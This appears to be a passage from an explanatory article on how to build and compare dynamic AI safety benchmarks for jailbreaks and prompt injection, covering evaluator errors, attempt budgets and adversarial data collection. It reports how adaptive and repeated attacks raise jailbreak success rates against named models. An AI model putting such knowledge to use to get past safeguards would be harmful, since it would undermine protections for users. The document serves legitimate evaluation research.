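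The evaluators share many mistakes, but the test doesn't show why. The items may be confusing, or the evaluators may all be too quick to flag responses. Four evaluators that each flag 90% of responses at random would each be right half the time on a balanced set. Nearly all the items that three of them get wrong would be harmless responses that they flagged. The fourth would flag 90% of those too, so its accuracy on these items would be about 10%, although no item is harder than another. Separate results for harmful and harmless items would help distinguish these explanations.

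Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors by the human labellers. The researchers' check, described earlier, suggests that about 5% of the labels may be wrong, or about 137 in the balanced set of 2,746 responses. If all of them passed the filter, they would make up 14% of the stress test.

ReliableBench makes the opposite selection, keeping the 41 of 100 HarmBench requests on which evaluators agreed with people most often, so that researchers can test attacks and target models with fewer wrong verdicts. Average accuracy on these requests is still only 70%, up from 57% or 53% on the full set (the paper gives both figures). Part of the rise is probably luck, because Schwinn and colleagues used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Leaving out requests that are hard to judge could also leave out important types of harm.

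Neither set updates automatically. As with any published set, developers can train an evaluator on the JudgeStressTest labels or tune it until it passes. To keep the test current, researchers would have to collect responses from new target models, have people label them and repeat the selection with newer evaluators.

The table compares all the designs. The entries for repeatability and cost are rough judgements.

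| Design | Tests | Freshness | Repeatability | Cost | Human labelling | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench | Classifiers and other language models | New items each round | High for a finished round | High, and rises as models improve | Second person checks items that fool the model | Low: data meant to be public |
| Gray Swan prompt injection arena | Target models | New scenarios and attacks each round | Low for a live contest, higher for selected attacks | High: $40,000 in prizes for one round | Programs and a judging model decide | High: most attacks go only to developers and governments |
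| GuardVal | Target models | New prompts for each target | Low: every target gets a different test | Low to moderate: model use | Attacking model decides | Method is public |
| DARWIN | Target models and guard models | Attacks adapt, but the pool is fixed during testing | Moderate | Moderate: up to 60 tries per request | GPT-4o decides | Low: code and pool are public |
| OpenAI's simulated users and multi-turn attackers | Target models | New conversations for each target | Low for outsiders | Moderate to high: long conversations, many attempts | Automated graders decide | High: mainly scores are public |
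| MLCommons v1.0 | Target models | New version at each release | High within a version, but only with authorised access | High: selection, review and testing | 859 responses used to choose and check the evaluator | High: attacks and altered prompts are private |
| JudgeStressTest | Evaluators | None | High: fixed responses and labels | High to build, low to reuse | Every item | Low: data are public |
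| ReliableBench | Target models, using requests that are easier to judge | None | Moderate: fixed requests, new responses | High to build, low to reuse | Used to choose the requests | Low: data are public |

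## Whether scores from changing benchmarks can be compared

Suppose the magicians' chatbot withstands 95% of attacks in March and 90% in April. It may have become worse at keeping secrets, but the society also wrote new requests for April and may have recruited better attackers, allowed them more tries or switched to another evaluator. Any of these changes could lower the score even if the chatbot stayed the same. Dynamic benchmarks include such changes by design, so comparing scores from two releases of a benchmark requires working out what changed besides the model.

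### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates future patients' chance of surviving. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the tester uses, what the attacker can do, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result.

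They give two conditions that together justify a comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that each reported rate accurately measures the corresponding probability.

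One of their examples is a published comparison in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and an established method succeeded on 31%. The new method collected 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the most promising one passed the evaluator, while the established method collected only one response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the new method works better per attempt.

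Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single response, and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The studies used different evaluators, but repetition alone could account for much of the attack's apparent effectiveness.

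Such differences can make results for the same model look contradictory. DARWIN's attacker, with up to 60 adaptive tries, succeeded on 99.7% of HarmBench requests against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the MLCommons benchmark, whose attacks don't adapt, the same model gave fewer unsafe responses with the attacks than without them. Both results could be accurate, because they estimate different probabilities.

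Scores may not measure what they are meant to, even when the attempt budgets match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from the earlier study. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy it was meant to test, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. A model that answered those two would look less safe even though its answers were acceptable.

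### A 12-point fall between releases

MLCommons reported an average Resilience Gap of 19.8 percentage points for text systems in version 0.5 of its benchmark, from October 2025, and 7.57 points in version 1.0 a year later. Maple and colleagues warn against taking this drop as evidence that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the models, requests, attacks and evaluator had all changed.

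The choice of models could explain much of the fall. In version 1.0, the three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged about −0.5. With the same averages, a panel of five small and five larger models would have had a gap of about 10 points, and a panel of only small models would have had a larger gap than version 0.5 reported. The published figures don't show how much the other changes contributed.

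### What the attempt budget does to a score

An attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets at each request. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 99.79% on OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, and its predecessor had 96.23%. The table shows what those rates would imply when attackers can keep trying, if the rates applied to single attempts. The first two columns of results assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

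| Attempts per request | Withstands all, at 99.79% per attempt | Withstands all, at 96.23% per attempt | Withstands all, at 99.79% on average but with unequal requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 68.1% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 2.1% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 73.3% |

If one release allowed 10 attempts and the next allowed 100, an unchanged model's score could fall from 98% to 81%. The scores of the two models in the table differ by less than four points with one attempt and by almost 79 points with 100 attempts.

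Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. As n grows, the share of requests on which the model withstands all n attempts then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α describes the shape of the curve. This is much slower than the exponential fall in the first two columns.

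The last column applies that formula with α set to 0.1 for illustration. Most requests then almost never lead to a jailbreak, and a few fairly often do. The model still withstands 99.79% of single attempts on average, but it withstands all 1,000 attempts on 73% of requests instead of 12%. If each request has its own fixed success rate and attempts on it are independent, the equal-rate formula gives the lowest possible share of requests withstood for that average.

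An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this rule, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that two attackers with the same number of responses may use very different amounts of computing, for instance if one uses other models for help. A benchmark can reduce the problem by reporting results at the same several budgets in every release, but the attackers must also stay comparable.

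### Error rates that cannot apply to the benchmark

Maple and colleagues report that, on the calibration items, their evaluator passed 16.4% of unsafe responses (its false non-violating rate) and flagged 37.9% of safe ones (its false violating rate, or false positive rate). Its recall was therefore 83.6%. The denominator matters because if 37.9% were instead the share of flagged responses that were safe, it would be compatible with almost any unsafe rate.

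If those rates held throughout the benchmark, the evaluator would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses, even if none were unsafe. But the reported unsafe rate was only 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% under attack, and even the most effective type of attack averaged only 35.7%. Correcting the 11.08% with these error rates would give a true rate of about −59%, which is impossible.

The evaluator's false positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the calibration items. If the evaluator was at least as likely to flag an unsafe response as a safe one, its false positive rate could not exceed the reported unsafe rate, which was 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. For unaltered requests about violent crimes, it flagged only 3 of 192 responses, so the limit is 1.6%.

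The choice of calibration responses is a likely reason. All 859 came from attacks on just 15 requests, and Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. The evaluator also first checks for refusals and passes any clear one, so its false positive rate would be lower on the benchmark if the benchmark contained many more clear refusals than the calibration set. Most calibration responses had only one human label, so labeling errors may also have contributed.

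The published error rates aren't enough to correct the benchmark's results. Even if the evaluator still missed 16.4% of unsafe responses, the true unsafe rate could be as high as 13.3% without attacks and 22.3% with them if every flag was right, or as low as zero if every flag was wrong. People would need to label responses from the benchmark itself to narrow those ranges.

### Negative gaps and relative grades

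The three models with negative Resilience Gaps were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet tell which is right. The models may be robust, or they may recognise the style of a known jailbreak and refuse regardless of the request. They may misunderstand the altered prompt and so give a harmless answer. The evaluator may also miss harm in an unusually formatted response.

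An evaluator's errors could produce a negative gap even if attacks made a model less safe. Suppose attacks raise the true unsafe rate from 10% to 14%, and the evaluator wrongly flags 3% of safe responses in both conditions. If it catches 84% of unsafe responses to plain requests but only 50% of unsafe responses to altered requests, the measured rate falls from 11.1% to 9.6%. The measured gap is then −1.5 points, although the true gap is 4 points.

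The choice of requests may also contribute, because MLCommons kept only requests on which its evaluator had flagged at least two systems. This favours requests whose safe answers the evaluator tends to flag as unsafe. An attack that changes the form of the answer could remove some of those false alarms.

Testers could distinguish some of these explanations by altering harmless requests in the same ways. A model that refused the altered requests would be reacting to their style, and one that gave irrelevant answers would probably not have understood them. To check the evaluator, people would have to label the responses the three models gave with and without attacks.

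MLCommons also gives each system a grade based on its unsafe rate divided by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "good", a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 is "fair" and anything higher is "poor". Maple and colleagues intend the ratio to cancel part of the error that all systems share, though they warn that errors may vary between systems and may not cancel evenly.

Dividing one system's unsafe rate by another's cancels the evaluator's misses if it misses the same share of every system's unsafe responses. If it catches 84% of them and never flags a safe response, all the rates shrink by the same factor and the ratios stay correct. Shared false positives don't cancel, because they add a similar amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 4% for the reference system and 12% for another, a ratio of 3 and a grade of "poor". If the evaluator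 catches 84% of unsafe responses but also flags 10% of safe ones, it reports rates of 13.0% and 18.9%, and the ratio drops to 1.46, which is graded "good". The evaluator still ranks the systems correctly, but its errors hide most of the relative difference between them.

The highest grade, "excellent", requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. Even a perfectly safe system could get this grade only if the evaluator wrongly flagged at most one in a thousand of its responses as unsafe.

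Grades may not be comparable across releases either, because they are relative to a reference model that can change. The reference is the second-safest of the smaller models when tested without attacks, and version 1.0 had only three smaller models. If the next release has a safer reference, a system's grade could drop even if the system stays the same.

### Objections to collecting failures

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building tests from a model's failures because such tests, they argue, reward models for being "different without being better". If a test contains only items that one model got wrong, another model can score higher just by making different mistakes. The test also leaves out skills the first model had mastered, so a later model could lose those skills without losing any points.

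Bowman and Dahl would rather make static benchmarks harder, larger and better labelled. The drawback is that detecting the same relative improvement takes many more items as accuracy rises. By a simple sampling calculation, detecting a 5% reduction in errors takes about 12 times as many items at 98% accuracy as at 80%. Bowman and Dahl put the difference at two orders of magnitude.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection on four language datasets. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, the model whose weaknesses determine which items stay. For each adversary, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the items that these classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

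The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, but they had three problems:

- Rankings depended on the adversary. On one inference dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and small differences could change the order.
- Models usually dropped several places in the ranking when they were tested on items filtered with the same underlying model. None ever moved up.
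- On the two datasets with individual human labels, stronger adversaries left more items on which people disagreed.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some instability is natural when scores are close to chance. They also have less evidence on items written by people, since they could examine only two such datasets. In the later rounds of one dataset, the model that the writers had tried to fool scored well below chance, but stronger models still tended to do better overall. Combining several adversaries might make a dataset fairer, but the selection would still favor disputed items.

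MLCommons tries to avoid this unfairness by excluding models that helped create its attacks, but it missed Qwen 2.5 7B, which helped generate one attack and choose attack settings and was among the eight models tested. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing the attack it helped generate would lower its unsafe rate under attack by at most one-tenth of its safe rate. If the unsafe rate were 30%, the drop would be at most 7 percentage points. This estimate doesn't include any effect from the model's role in choosing the settings.

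The objection that failures are unlike ordinary use is more serious for evaluators than for target models, because real attackers also search for target models' failures. Many of the responses evaluators judge are plain refusals. A test made of evaluators' past mistakes can't show how often they misjudge refusals, and that error rate is needed to correct an attack success rate.

Bowman and Dahl accept a different adversarial design, in which organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems and also run a conventional test. Gray Swan's arena resembles the comparison in this design because contestants could attack all 13 models, although they did not divide their effort evenly.

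### Whether more rounds keep helping

Shirali and colleagues showed mathematically that three rounds of collecting failures can greatly reduce errors, but further rounds may not. The result assumes that a perfect classifier exists, that the real cases it has to handle stay fixed, that writers find every kind of case the current model gets wrong, and that there is enough data to ignore sampling error.

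If developers could fit each round's data perfectly, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so a majority vote of three models would always be right. If each round allows even a small error rate, ε, a model can repeat earlier models' mistakes. For example, if ε is 5% and the data combine 20 equally weighted parts, such as the failures found in 20 different rounds, a model could get one whole part wrong and still meet the limit. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which the majority vote's error rate is at least ε²/8, or about 0.03% when ε is 5%.

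This is a worst case, so some sequences of rounds may do better. To see what usually happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on images and 50 times on sentence pairs. They kept only items that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error rates still levelled off above zero.

Wrong labels also accumulate in the collected data and soon affect a substantial share of it if the proportion of randomly labelled cases exceeds ε.

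Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) report a more encouraging result in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They collected 20 rounds of sentences about ten short passages in three ways: with no model to fool, with a fixed model to fool, and with a model they retrained after each round. Each method produced 11,000 sentences before checking. Collecting sentences with no model to fool gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, models trained on sentences collected with the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than models trained on sentences collected with no model, on a separate test written by experts who weren't trying to fool a model.

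The two results are compatible. The experiment shows that many rounds can work better than ordinary data collection, while the theorem concerns whether errors keep falling towards zero. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because performance was levelling off. Both results concern training data, and a test that no longer helps developers build better models might still rank them correctly. The theorem also assumes that the real cases stay fixed. If attackers invent new methods, those cases change, so new rounds could remain useful for finding new weaknesses.

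### Four ways to keep scores comparable

Organisers of a dynamic benchmark can keep some parts fixed or measure how much those parts have changed, but freezing everything would make the benchmark static again.

| Remedy | Main cost | Changes it controls for | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed set of anchor items | Part of each release goes to old items, which must stay secret | Items | Changes in the attacker, budget and evaluator, unless these are also fixed for the anchors |
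| Rerunning old models on each release | Computing, and continued access to old models | Items, attacker, budget and evaluator | Evaluator errors that differ between models, and items selected against an old model |
| Human labels on a sample from every round | Skilled labour | Evaluator | Changes in items, attacker and budget |
| Retirement rules set in advance | Ending or restarting a series of scores | None directly | All changes, though organisers have less freedom to choose a convenient moment |

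Rerunning an old model on the new release of a benchmark gives the most direct comparison, because both models then face the same test. Suppose an old model withstands 90% of attacks in the first release but 80% in the second. Its odds of withstanding an attack have fallen from 9 to 4, a factor of 2.25. A new model withstands 88% in the second release, which is odds of 7.3. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 16.5, equivalent to about 94% in the first release. The new model is probably more robust than the old one, even though its 88% is lower than the old model's original 90%.

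This calculation assumes that the second release is harder by the same factor for both models. If the organisers had chosen its items because the old model failed on them, the factor would be too large and would make the new model look better than it is. Rerunning several old models that were not used to choose the items is therefore safer.

Anchor items work similarly, but they link releases through shared items instead of shared models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends this method, which is common in educational testing. It discusses two versions of a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Scores from the two versions can't be compared because the items changed, but one partly shared benchmark might link them.

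*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines anchors with newly generated items. It uses the Rasch model, in which the odds of success depend on the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. An item can serve as an anchor only if at least one reference model succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time. New items are then placed on the same difficulty scale as the anchors.

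Anchors lose their value if developers train on them. Models would then do better on the anchors but not on the new items, so the new items would seem harder than they are and the adjusted scores would be too high. Anchors also provide little information if every model scores near 100% on them. An adaptive test has no fixed prompts to repeat, so its organisers would have to keep an old version of the attacker and run it with the old budget.

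Organisers can also save old responses and grade them again whenever the evaluator changes. This is cheap, but matching averages can hide changes in individual scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of judging models from the same families score the same research proposals. For one family, the upgrade changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%, partly because nearly all the scores were tied. Almost all the differences on individual proposals remained after the new scores were adjusted to match the old average. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version on a fixed set of items before using it, which takes about 200 calls to the model.

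*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar problems in essay marking. One model upgrade moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, and another model version became unavailable during the study. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of five shifts, and 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error.

Safety tests will probably need more labels than this, because evaluators can make different errors on different models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting error rates separately for each. Measuring a false positive rate of about 10% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 safe responses. Testing eight models with and without attacks would therefore take about 2,200, far more than the 859 responses MLCommons labelled. Measuring recall would also require unsafe responses. People should also relabel some old responses in each round,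 in case their own standards have changed.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark, for instance once the best models are statistically indistinguishable. Removing individual items can change a model's score even if its behaviour hasn't changed. If a model withstands 950 of 1,000 attacks and the organisers drop 500 that every model withstands, its score falls from 95% to 90%. Rescoring old results on the remaining items makes them comparable with new ones. Keeping a small sample of the dropped attacks would also show whether a later model is vulnerable to them.
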